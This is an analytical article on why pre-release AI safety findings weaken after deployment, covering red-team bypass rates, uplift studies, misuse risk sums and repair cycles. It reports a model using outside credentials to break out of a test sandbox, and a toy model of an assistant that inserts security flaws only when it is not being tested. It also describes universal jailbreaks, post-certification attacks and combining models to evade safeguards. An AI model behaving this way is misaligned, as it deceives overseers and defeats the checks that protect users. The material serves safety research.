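# How attackers, rival developers and markets change the value of AI safety evidence after deployment

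## What a safety finding says and what it assumes

Before an AI company releases a new model, it assesses whether the model could help cause serious harm and whether the protections around it are good enough. Company staff do most of this work and outside specialists do the rest. The results usually appear in a long public document called a system card. A *safety finding* is any result of this work that someone uses to argue that the model's risk is acceptable. For example, a finding might be that the model fails at a dangerous task, or that it could do the task but reliably refuses.

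After a model is released, some people try to misuse it, competitors try to match it, and businesses build it into products that nobody has tested. *Adaptation* means changes like these, which attackers, rivals, customers or app makers make in response to a deployed model or its safeguards. Because of adaptation, a finding that was accurate on release day can be a poor guide to the risk a few months later. How poor a guide it is depends on what the testers measured and assumed.

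A *safeguard* is a measure that stops or detects harmful use, such as training a model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, or limiting who gets access. A *bypass* is any success in getting the model's help with something the safeguards are meant to prevent. The American developer Anthropic offers the same underlying model in two forms. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A finding about Fable's safeguards need not hold for Mythos. It would apply even less to an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because users can remove the safeguards.

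Testers also need a *threat model*, a description of who might cause harm with the model, how, and with what resources. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) assumed the attacker was a lone novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Evidence that such a person would fail is not evidence that a state laboratory would fail.

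### The evidence a developer gathers

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do. Testers choose tasks that stand in for the dangerous activity, and they often test a version without safety training so that refusals do not lower the score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has typical examples. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the company's 0.80 threshold for a notable capability, and 0.58 on a set of virology questions where experts averaged about 0.22. Anthropic therefore treats the model as possibly able to help people with basic technical training produce a known weapon, and its argument for release relies on the safeguards.

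The safeguards need testing too, so developers pay a group of people, called a red team, to try to get past them. In the procedure that Clymer and colleagues describe, each member works through a list of harmful requests, and the result is a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* instead gives the chance that a safeguard breaks within one attempt. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, that chance was 5.7% in the chemical tests and 6.2% in the biological ones.

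In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that readers need results both with and without safeguards, because the two measure different things. If a model has dangerous capabilities without safeguards but refuses consistently with them, controlled access may still be safe enough, but releasing the weights clearly is not. If the model lacks those capabilities even without safeguards, weak refusals matter less for now, though they are a bad sign for its successor.

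Uplift studies measure how much a model helps a person. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public uplift trial in a physical biology laboratory. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the production of a virus. Four of the 77 people who had the internet and the leading AI models, with safety filters off, completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

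So few people finished that the comparison could hardly have detected a moderate effect, which makes the result less reassuring than it looks. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are consistent with models being useless to novices or doubling their chances. Computer-based studies are easier to run but leave out the hands-on work. One of them, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), recruited 10 people without a science background and 47 with one.

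Assessments of the model's own behaviour test whether it deceives users, ignores limits or works around controls when nobody is trying to misuse it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and that most of the tasks had no solution inside it. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of them. The article also reports that the new models voiced suspicion of being under test more often than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic concedes makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

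A developer can combine all this into a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The scope matters most after release because it contains the conditions under which the argument is valid. The paper's sketch of a case for a current model allows for one year of expected gains from better prompting and tooling, and requires a new case once the model has gone past that allowance. Most findings have no such expiry terms or validity conditions.

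### What a finding takes for granted

The most obvious condition is the model version. Anthropic's sandbox figure was 39% for Mythos 5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. A single system card can also mix versions. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran the automated tests for novel weapons on the final model, while the human red team generally used an earlier snapshot that the company considered representative. Developers know that results do not automatically carry over from one version to the next. When OpenAI updated two released models, it published new safety results for them, including tests of resistance to bypass attempts, in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

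A finding also depends on how hard the attackers tried. A persistent attacker's chance of success differs from the success rate for a single attempt. If each attempt had a 5.7% chance of success and attempts were independent, someone who made twenty would succeed at least once about 69% of the time (1 − 0.943²⁰). In practice, attempts aren't independent. An account ban might end the series at the fifth attempt, and an attacker who learns from failure will do better than the formula predicts.

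A safety finding also depends on the tools around the model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe an early cybersecurity test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of software flaws. When another team put the same model inside better supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with repeated attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. They make a partial exception for misuse, where testers need only do better than attackers would. This standard is easier to meet, but it ties the finding to what attackers have at the time.

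A safety finding also depends on which rival models are available, the condition people most easily overlook. Hong and colleagues compared AI with the internet alone and blocked every chatbot for the control group, so their result is about AI models as a group against a world without them. A company deciding whether to release one more model may prefer to compare it with a world where rivals' models are already available. The added risk in that comparison, called the marginal risk, could be near zero even if AI as a whole helps attackers a great deal. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that a company's protections also do less good when other companies lack comparable ones.

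### How a finding loses force

A finding can stop supporting its conclusion because the system has changed. If the developer retrains the model, adjusts a filter or opens access to more people, the old result describes a deployment that no longer exists.

It can also happen because the world changes while the system stays the same. Clymer and colleagues expect this for safeguards. Once a model is public, many more people can look for ways around its protections, and those who find one may share it, even if they mean no harm.

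A finding may also have been wrong from the start, with better tests later revealing the error. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) identify three assumptions behind tests of an existing model: that the testers thought of every relevant route to harm, that a model that fails the stand-in task would also fail the dangerous one, and that the testers drew out the model's full ability. If any of these was false when the test was run, the finding was always weaker evidence than people believed. Anthropic plans to retire one biology test for roughly this reason, because it increasingly doubts that success on the test is good evidence that the resulting designs would work. In the document that describes this plan, Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from the model's own behaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to its increased uncertainty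 after disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

Adaptation can change the system, as when a developer loosens a filter because customers complain, and it can change the world around the system. It can't make a sound test unsound in retrospect, but it often exposes an error that was already there, because thousands of motivated people will try things that a small red team missed.

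It is sometimes hard to tell whether a finding was overtaken by a change in the world or was wrong from the start. The claim that GPT-4 Turbo exploits 5% of these flaws with the software used in the test stayed true after better software appeared, but the broader claim that the model is bad at exploiting them had been false all along. The distinction matters because a change in the world calls for repeating the test, while an error in the method casts doubt on every other finding that came from it.

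### A simple sum for misuse risk

To see what a response does to a finding, it helps to have a formula in which the finding is only one part. A simple one is:

**expected harmful events a year = capable attackers × share who try this model × chance of a bypass × added chance of success**

Capable attackers are the people who have the intent and resources for a serious attempt in a given year. The added chance of success is the amount by which the model's help raises the odds that such an attempt works. The following numbers are invented for illustration and describe no real threat:

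100 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.02

Twenty of a hundred capable attackers try this model each year. On average, one of the twenty gets past the safeguards, and the model's help raises that person's chance of success by two percentage points. That amounts to 0.02 additional successful attacks a year, or one every fifty years. Because the terms are multiplied, increasing any one of them tenfold increases the total tenfold.

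Published risk models have the same basic structure with more terms. Anterola and colleagues multiply the yearly number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the number of actors, attempts per actor, the chance of success at each step and the damage. The product above leaves out damage, so it measures how many events occur but not how severe they are. It also assumes that each attacker makes one attempt a year.

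| Factor | Starting number | Evidence that speaks to it | Who can move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable attackers | 100 | Crime and intelligence data, expert estimates | Attackers who gain skill; rival developers and app makers whose products reduce the skill needed |
| Share who try this model | 0.2 | Expert estimates; usage data after release | Attackers choosing between models; rival developers offering alternatives; app makers widening access |
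| Chance of a bypass | 0.05 | Red-team tests of safeguards | Attackers sharing methods; customers pressing for fewer refusals; app makers changing the model's setting |
| Added chance of success | 0.02 | Capability evaluations, uplift studies | Attackers and app makers adding tools; rival developers offering the same help |

Pre-release testing usually measures only the chance of a bypass and the added chance of success. Because the product is about misuse, it mostly excludes assessments of the model's own behaviour, but that behaviour still affects it indirectly. A model that complies more readily with harmful requests makes a bypass more likely, and one that acts differently when it suspects a test makes the other measurements less trustworthy.

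Estimates of the number of attackers and their choice of model rest on rough judgement. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) built a six-part model of epidemics caused by lone attackers, using case studies, comparisons with other kinds of event, interviews and a forecasting survey. He put the yearly probability of such an epidemic at 0.15% without further AI progress, with a range from 0.02% to 1.4%, and at about 1% if AI came to teach both the laboratory skills and the planning. He also let the number of attempts respond to the technology. In the scenario with AI help, the share of capable science graduates who would try in a given year doubles from about 0.03 to 0.06 per million. Clymer and colleagues instead assume a fixed number of attempts a year. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, though a developer could make all of them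 cautious.

The evidence gives little reason to think it is safe to assume that attackers stay the same. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) contains nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack, and AI raised the estimated risk in seven of them. The paper attributes the increase to all four of its factors (actors, attempts, success and damage), with none dominant. Criminals also already have other suppliers. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* mentions underground marketplaces that sell ready-made AI tools to people who lack the skill to attack unaided.

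When a rival developer releases a model that gives the same help, the estimated risk from this model falls, even though attackers stay as dangerous as before or become more so. Some attackers switch to the rival, so a smaller share try this one. This model also adds less to the remaining attackers' chance of success, because they could have got the same help elsewhere.

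## Why a test result means less when someone can respond to it

Two of the four factors in that sum come from tests. How much anyone can learn from a clean test depends on two probabilities: the chance that an unsafe system would have passed it, and the chance that a safe one would have. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and it converts the odds before the test into the odds after it:

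**odds of unsafe after a clean test = odds before × (chance of passing if unsafe ÷ chance of passing if safe)**

A safe system nearly always passes a sensible test, so the strength of a pass as evidence of safety depends almost entirely on how likely an unsafe system would be to fail.

### Faults that strike at random and faults that wait

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, imagine a company that runs a coding assistant on 1,000 test tasks before customers use it 10,000 times. The company starts with a 50% probability that the assistant is unsound, meaning that it puts security flaws into the code it writes. If an unsound assistant inserts a flaw in 1% of tasks at random, its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. A clean run therefore lowers the probability that the assistant is unsound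 from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000.

Now suppose that the assistant inserts flaws in its work for customers but not in its work on tests. A system can do this without scheming. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, an example Kovařík and colleagues give, diesel cars carried software that recognised an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode until it ended. An unsound assistant of this kind is as certain to pass as a sound one, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay even after 1,000 clean tests or a million. The test record is accurate, but it doesn't show whether customers will get flawed work.

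An intermediate case is an assistant that acts as if it planned ahead but can't tell tests from real use, so it must have the same flaw rate in both. A high rate does more damage after release but makes discovery in testing more likely. If the assistant gains nothing from a release in which it behaves well, its best compromise is about one flaw in every 1,000 tasks.

| How an unsound assistant behaves | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Probability that it is unsound, once it has passed | Expected flaws in 10,000 uses after release |
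|---|---|---|---|
| Random flaws in 1% of tasks | 0.00004 | 0.004% | 100 |
| Strategic, can't tell tests from real use | 0.37 | 27% | 10 |
| Strategic, can tell them apart | 1 | 50% | up to 10,000 |

In the middle row, if the company ran 10,000 tests instead of 1,000, the assistant's best flaw rate would drop tenfold, cutting the expected damage from about ten flaws to about one. The assistant would be no easier to expose, because it would still pass 37% of the time.

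Even that can fail if the assistant has partial clues about whether it is being tested. If customers' tasks often contain something that never appears in a test, an unsound assistant may do best by behaving well until it sees that thing. It then passes every test, however many the company runs. Kovařík and colleagues present these as toy models, and warn that the more comforting one no longer applies if the assistant can do harm in ways that testers wouldn't notice.

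In tests for misuse, a red team usually stands in for the attackers who will respond after release. The numerator of the ratio is then the chance that the team would miss a bypass that attackers will later find. Suppose, for illustration, that this chance is 40% and that such a bypass is as likely to exist as not. A clean red-team report then lowers the probability of one from 50% to about 29%. Attackers who keep looking for longer can find harder bypasses, which the team is more likely to have missed, so the same report is weaker evidence about the first year after release than about the first week.

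### How much harm a certificate can let through

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, October 2026) calculates how much an attacker can achieve by waiting. An evaluator runs a robot or software agent through a series of trials, checks whether each one contains a harmful event, and certifies the system if such events appear rare enough. An attacker who can interfere with the system, for instance by altering the information it receives, waits until it is certified before doing so.

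The theorem has several premises. The attacker can see that the evaluator has issued the certificate and still has access afterwards. Nobody can revoke the certificate, and nobody inspects the system once it has one. While the attacker lies low, everything the evaluator can observe has the same probabilities as it would with no attacker present. Under these conditions, the expected number of extra harmful events over the next H trials can reach

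**H × (v − p) × (1 − g)**

where v is the chance of a harmful event in a trial under attack, p is the ordinary chance, and 1 − g is the chance that the evaluator certifies a sound system. Singh takes p from a simulated task in which robots' planned movements brought them too close together in 9 of 40 calibration runs, which gives 0.225. With v = 0.9, 40 uninspected trials and g = 0.05, the excess is 40 × 0.675 × 0.95, or about 26 events. Without an attacker, 40 trials would produce about nine events in all.

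Until the compromised system is certified, it is statistically identical to a sound one, so it earns a certificate exactly as often. After that, each trial adds v − p to the expected excess.

No detail of the test except g enters this argument, so a stricter test can't lower the figure by itself. It can, however, require many more trials. Where the ordinary event rate is 45%, Singh calculates that ruling out a rate one percentage point higher would take about 22,900 trials on average, against the 40 that his experiments allowed. An evaluator who ran all of them would know much more about the system's behaviour during the assessment but would be just as exposed afterwards. Changing g would lower the figure to 13.5 if the evaluator turned away half of all sound systems, and to zero if the evaluator certified nothing.

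The test's statistical guarantee still holds, because it only limits the chance of certifying a system whose event rate is high during the assessment, and the attacker keeps the rate low until the assessment is over.

Any real improvement requires changing the premises. A developer can cut off the attacker's access, or the evaluator can keep the certificate revocable and continue monitoring, which Singh shows can limit the excess. Concealing the moment of certification probably isn't enough. In simulated robot and banking tasks, Singh found that attacks delayed until after certification caused many violations, and that an AI controller could infer from noisy hints when certification had happened.

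Among AI models, the premises fit open-weight releases best. Everyone can see the release, nobody can recall the files, and the developer cannot see what people do with them. A developer that runs a model on its own computers, by contrast, can monitor use, close accounts and withdraw the model. The premises also require the attacker to stay out of sight during testing, which anyone who appears only after release does without trying.

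An attacker like this could achieve 26 events, but the formula leaves out the probability that such an attacker exists. If that probability were 1%, the expected excess would be about a quarter of an event.

### Older versions of the problem

Economists faced this problem long before AI developers did. Forecasting models of the post-war American economy implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that the models couldn't support that conclusion, however well they forecast the next few quarters. A seller who sees the price of her goods rise can't tell at once whether demand for them has grown or all prices are rising. She guesses that demand explains part of the rise, and produces more. If inflation stays high, sellers come to expect it and output returns to its earlier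 level.

People choose what to do based on the policy they expect, so changing the policy changes the relationships that economists estimated from past data. Economists call this the Lucas critique, and it also applies to usage data. If a developer sees little misuse while a strict filter is in place, that gives no reason to expect little misuse without the filter. Similarly, a developer's good record of predicting next month's misuse under today's safeguards doesn't show that it can predict the effects of changing them.

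Lucas thought people's responses could be predictable when a government announced a change of rules and everyone understood it, because forecasters and citizens would then share a view of what was coming. This reasoning applies poorly to AI, because attackers don't share their view with forecasters and a new model is often a new kind of event. Lucas doubted that anyone could accurately assess even the American investment tax credit of 1962, because the policy was so novel. He was also studying the combined behaviour of many firms and households, whereas one unusual attacker could account for much of the risk from a model.

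*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, a rule for accepting or rejecting inputs. Contestant sees the rule and may alter an input before submitting it, but loses points for doing so. Acceptance scores +1 and rejection −1, so Contestant makes a change only if it loses fewer than 2 points by making it. The paper gives the example of a school that learns that children from homes with many books do better. If it admits pupils on that basis, parents can buy books that nobody will read.

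If Jury knows the costs, she can allow for them. Suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 200 books, and each extra book costs a family 0.02. No family will buy 100 or more, so the school can require 300. Families with more than 200 books will buy any they need to reach 300, and everyone else will find it too expensive. The school admits the children it wanted, but it has made honest families buy books too.

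Hardt and colleagues give an efficient way to find near-optimal rules when costs have a simple structure like this one. They also prove that the problem is NP-hard for general costs, so no efficient method exists unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong. A later paper, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), contains a similar hardness result for the more modest goal of finding a rule that no small change would improve.

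A filter on requests to a chatbot is a classifier of this kind, and an attacker who disguises a request is playing Contestant. The theory fits well in that the disguise doesn't make the request any less harmful, just as unread books don't make a child better at school. It also explains why keeping the filter secret is a weak defence, since outsiders can learn about a rule by watching its decisions. The theory fits poorly where it assumes that Jury knows how much effort a disguise takes and that this amount stays fixed. One attacker may spend weeks finding a disguise, but once that person publishes it, the next attacker can reuse it with almost no effort. In an experiment on spam, Hardt and colleagues found that their method beat a standard classifier even when their estimate of the effort was somewhat wrong. That is encouraging about small errors, but it doesn't show that the method would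 still work after such a large drop in effort.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, do without a cost function and ask only how far the data move when the model changes. Let θ stand for the settings of a deployed model, D(θ) for the mix of cases it meets once people have reacted to it, and ℓ for the loss, a score of how badly it handles a case. The performative risk is

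**PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ)**

The model, θ, affects both the loss on each case and the distribution of cases, D. A test before release scores the new model on cases that arose under an older model or no model, so the loss uses the new θ but D does not.

A common remedy is to retrain on the new cases, and then to do it again when those change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this settles down if

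**ε < γ/β**

Here ε limits how far the mix of cases shifts per unit change in θ, β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the loss's minimum curvature. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the settling point by at most εβ/γ. With ε = 0.2 and β/γ = 2, that limit is 0.4, so five rounds close at least about 99% of the gap.

If people react too strongly to a model's predictions, retraining can cycle without settling. In Perdomo and colleagues' simplest example, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts 0.5 or more and 1 otherwise, so each retrained model jumps to the opposite extreme. Developers who kept retraining a filter on last month's attacks could similarly alternate between blocking one attack method and blocking another.

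Even when retraining settles on a stable model, the result may be poor. A stable model is the best one for the cases it brings about, but a different model might have brought about better cases. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out that a stable model can be far from the one with the lowest performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the cases it brings about. For example, retraining could settle on a filter that a few attacks keep bypassing, when another design would have discouraged most attackers from trying.

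Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues apply this thinking to advanced AI in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026). They expect people, institutions and other AI systems to adapt to a deployed system at different speeds. They also argue that the more aggressively a system exploits patterns in past data, the sooner people's reactions make those patterns obsolete.

This seems right as a general picture of deployed AI, but the theorem about retraining is harder to apply. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the reaction to a given model never changes, so deploying it twice would produce the same cases both times. But attackers remember what they have learned, so a filter that worked in March may fail in September even if nobody has changed it. The theorem also requires the loss to have a curvature that the loss of a large neural network doesn't have.

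The economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation breaks the relationship between a goal and the measure that stands in for it. Some of these effects occur without an opponent. For instance, an examiner who picks the highest scorers also picks people who were lucky on the day.

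In the adversarial kind, someone with different goals causes the breakdown. They may exploit a measure they know the authorities will use, or respond to a reward the authorities offer. The usual example of the second, which may be a legend, is that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

The cobra story fits developers better than attackers. If a model's release depends on a test, people at the company have a reason to raise the score, and some ways of raising it don't reduce the danger. Most attackers want the model's help and don't care about the developer's measure, but they make it less reliable in the process. The categories also don't indicate how quickly a measure will fail.

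The school's 300-book threshold is fixed, and it works because the school set it with the parents' response in mind. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that no fixed measure can capture a target that moves in response to it. The claim is much more plausible where adapting keeps getting easier, as it does when attackers share their methods.

### Findings that others can't undo

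Nothing an attacker or rival does later can make some findings false. If testers have watched a model complete a dangerous task and checked the work, that version can do the task with the tools they used. This holds even for a system that games its tests. Kovařík and colleagues note that such a system may underperform on purpose, so its test performance is still a lower bound on what it can do. Later effort can only raise that bound, as better supporting software did for GPT-4 Turbo.

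A test result can set a lower bound on a model's capability but not on the harm it can do, because defenders may repair the flaws it can exploit. A demonstrated bypass of a safeguard is less durable than a demonstrated capability, because the developer can fix the safeguard. With an open-weight model, though, the bypass keeps working on copies that people downloaded before the fix.

A reassuring finding can last if it rests on something that other people can't easily change. So when a model fails at a dangerous task, the reason matters. If it only lacked a suitable tool, outsiders may supply one within weeks. If it lacked knowledge that only further training could provide, most users of a closed model can do little about it, but anyone with the money and skill can train an open-weight model further.

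## How attackers change methods, models and targets after a release

An attacker stopped by a safeguard can keep trying or take the request to another model. Some attackers don't want a model's help and instead attack an AI system their victim already uses. Pre-release tests mostly cover the attacker who keeps trying.

### More effort against the same safeguard

The clearest public measurements come from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that has studied more than 30 leading AI systems. Its experts pose as attackers and look for a universal bypass, a method that works across a whole range of prohibited requests and gets answers about as accurate as those from an unprotected model of similar ability. They found one in every system they tested, though the time it took varied, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October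 2025.

Xander Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the institute, gave several of the times:

| What the testers compared | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, on biology | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | about 40 |
| One model, on other harmful topics and on biology | 10 minutes | about 5 hours | about 30 |
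| Recent models from different companies, on biology | 30 minutes | about 5 hours | about 10 |

Attackers broke open-weight models very quickly, in about the same time as the less well-defended closed ones. Differences between topics are the easiest to overlook. A company may publish an impressive result about biology even though attackers can break the same model in minutes on another topic, and a reader who applies the result to the whole model will be badly wrong.

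The ten-minute and seven-hour figures also measure somewhat different things. For the earlier model, the expert used a bypass that was already public, whereas for the later one, the expert had to invent a new bypass. If the expert had published it, the next attacker might have needed only minutes, at least until the developer fixed the fault. Bypass time therefore depends on what attackers already know as well as on the safeguard, and it can fall suddenly without any change to the model.

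Davies calls expert time a rough metric, and two models are a small sample. A novice would probably need much longer than an expert. The fortyfold rise may understate how much harder the task became for someone whose skill stayed the same, because his team's methods have become more sophisticated each time defences improved.

Most of the improvement in models' resistance to attack came from spending on defences. When the AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attack in a public competition, the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). A developer therefore can't assume that its next model will resist attackers better just because it is more capable.

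In 2025, researchers adapted their attacks to 12 recently proposed defences and got past all of them, although most of these defences had stopped almost every attack in their original tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds of testing in which the institute found universal bypasses of the model's cybersecurity safeguards every time, often within hours. Some kept working through long autonomous tasks, including the discovery of software flaws. Real attackers would probably have needed longer because, unlike the institute's testers, they can't read the safety monitor's reasoning or see immediately how the filters classified a request. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the reported bypasses, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. If many similar bypasses exist, blocking one does little to delay the discovery of another.

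OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two months later. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), four private red-teaming firms looked for bypasses that would get prohibited help without making the model worse at the work, and found none. Cybersecurity bypasses from earlier models no longer produced a working attack in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI did find new bypasses when it searched with access to the model's reasoning and to internal safeguard policies, and it then took steps to block them. Some of these might not have met the firms' criteria, and OpenAI may have fixed some before the firms began. Unless that accounts for all of them, four experienced teams missed bypasses they could have found, which is a reason not to treat a clean red-team report as close to proof.

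The evidence suggests that a model works nearly as well for someone who has tricked it, so the last factor in the misuse sum falls little. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks under the best universal bypass that OpenAI had found by automated search, compared with 83.6% without it. The institute's bypasses also seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. With the safeguards on, OpenAI's automated attack succeeded on 10% of tasks at first and on none after the company's repairs. If the repairs had failed, the attacker would have had nearly all of the model's ability.

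### Finding, sharing and repairing

What matters after release is how often a working bypass exists, and that depends on the speed of repair as well as the speed of discovery. Suppose attackers need D days on average to find a bypass, and the developer then needs P days to notice and repair it, after which the search starts again. Each cycle lasts D + P days, and the safeguard is open for P of them:

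**share of time open = P / (D + P)**

If D is 40 days and P is 4 days, the safeguard is open 9% of the time. If D falls to 4 days, it is open half the time. This share depends only on the ratio of D to P, so if attackers became ten times faster, the developer would have to make repairs ten times faster too, in under ten hours, to get back to 9%.

Release alone can produce a change of this size. If one skilled team would take 40 days on average, with the same chance of success each day, ten such teams working independently would have their first success after about four days on average. So even if the red team correctly estimated its own search time, that estimate could be a poor guide to how soon someone succeeds once the public joins in.

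The formula is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that attackers stop looking once they find a bypass. If they keep looking, they may have a second bypass ready when the developer closes the first. The share of time with at least one bypass open is then 1 − e^(−P/D), which is 9.5% in the first case and 63% in the second case.

AI may also be speeding up the discovery of weaknesses more than their repair. Goncalo Magalhaes, head of security at the Portuguese firm Immunefi, thinks this is true of ordinary software, where AI has made weaknesses easy to find but people still fix them at human speed (The National, *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn*, 2026). AI safeguards may be a little different, since their developers can automate part of the defence too. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal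 bypasses of GPT-5.6, and planned to keep searching after release.

Publishing a bypass gives the method to people who could never have found it, but it also lets the developer learn what to fix. Suppose there are twenty attackers, each new bypass takes 40 days to find, and the developer repairs a public bypass in 4 days but takes 60 to notice one that its finder keeps secret. A secret bypass is then available to one attacker 60% of the time, an average of 3% across all twenty, while a public one is available to all of them 9% of the time. Publication is worse on these numbers, but secrecy is worse if the attacker with the secret is much more dangerous than each of the others. Bug bounties, which reward people for reporting bypasses, are meant to alert the developer without making the method public.

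For an open-weight model, whose copies the developer can't repair, P has no end and the share of time open approaches 100%.

The invented misuse sum used 0.05 for the chance of a bypass. In terms of the formula, this could be a safeguard with D = 76 and P = 4, which is open 5% of the time, and an attacker who turns up on a random day and can use whatever bypass is circulating. If D drops to 4, the chance rises to 0.5:

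100 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.2

That is one additional successful attack every five years instead of every fifty. The model is no more capable than before, and the red team's report still accurately describes what the team found.

An attacker who can wait will do better than one who tries at random times. With D = 40 and P = 4, there are about eight openings a year, and anyone who keeps checking will find one. How useful it is depends on the kind of attack. In the biology threat model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card, an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. If the project takes months, most of the questions will come up while the safeguard is closed. OpenAI estimates that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, but an automated system could complete those in an afternoon. Being open 9% of the time might therefore be tolerable for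 biology and much less so for cybersecurity.

Bypasses also differ in how much they let through. OpenAI is much less concerned about a bypass that works for a single task than about a universal one, because having to find a new bypass at every step would slow an attacker down and disrupt the work. When Anthropic put its model Claude Fable 5 back into service after a withdrawal, it published a draft scale for rating the severity of bypasses. A developer using such a scale could work out D separately for the most severe bypasses, which would give readers more information than reporting only whether testers found any bypasses.

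### Moving to another model or account

A developer that detects misuse can refuse more requests, limit the account or close it. OpenAI does all of these, and applies a stricter version of Astra's refusals to accounts it considers high-risk. Attackers can respond by moving to another company's model, which may be easier to misuse. In the institute's measurements, half an hour's work on one company's model could achieve what took five hours on another's.

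When attackers leave for a rival's model, the first developer's record looks better even if the total risk rises. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that twenty attackers a year try a well-protected model, each has a 5% chance of bypassing its safeguards, and each bypass has a 2% chance of leading to a successful attack. Stricter bans then drive ten of them to a rival model whose safeguards fail half the time. The expected number of successful attacks through the first model halves, from 0.02 a year to 0.01. If the rival's model is equally helpful to attackers, the ten who left add 10 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.1, and the total rises more than fivefold, to 0.11.

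If the rival's model is only a quarter as helpful, the total still rises, to 0.035. The bans would then reduce the total only if more than six of the ten gave up instead of moving. A developer usually can't see what people do after it closes their accounts, so its own data won't show how many gave up.

For many purposes, an attacker might prefer an open-weight model because no company is watching requests or closing accounts. Open-weight models are somewhat less capable. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that the leading ones perform on cybersecurity tasks like closed models released four to seven months earlier. An attacker who needs only the abilities of those older closed models has little reason to try to get past the safeguards on newer ones.

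Attackers can also combine models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt first clearly demonstrated this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). They paired a strong, well-protected model with a weaker one that refused less, and gave each the parts of a task that suited it. The pair produced hacking scripts, insecure code and manipulative posts far more often than either model did alone. The strong model contributed only work that looked harmless, so the attack didn't count as bypassing safeguards by the usual definition.

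This exposes a gap in the misuse sum, which counts the model's help only when a bypass succeeds. Suppose that the 95% of attackers who fail to find a bypass still get enough ordinary help to raise their chance of success by half a percentage point, a quarter of what a bypass would give them. The expected number of successful attacks is then

20 × (0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.005) = 0.115

a year, against 0.02 when only bypasses count. Most of the risk now comes from people whom the safeguards never stopped because they never asked for anything prohibited. These numbers are as invented as the earlier ones, and half a point might be far too much for help that an attacker could get from a textbook. But no amount of red-teaming would reveal it, because a red team measures the chance of a bypass.

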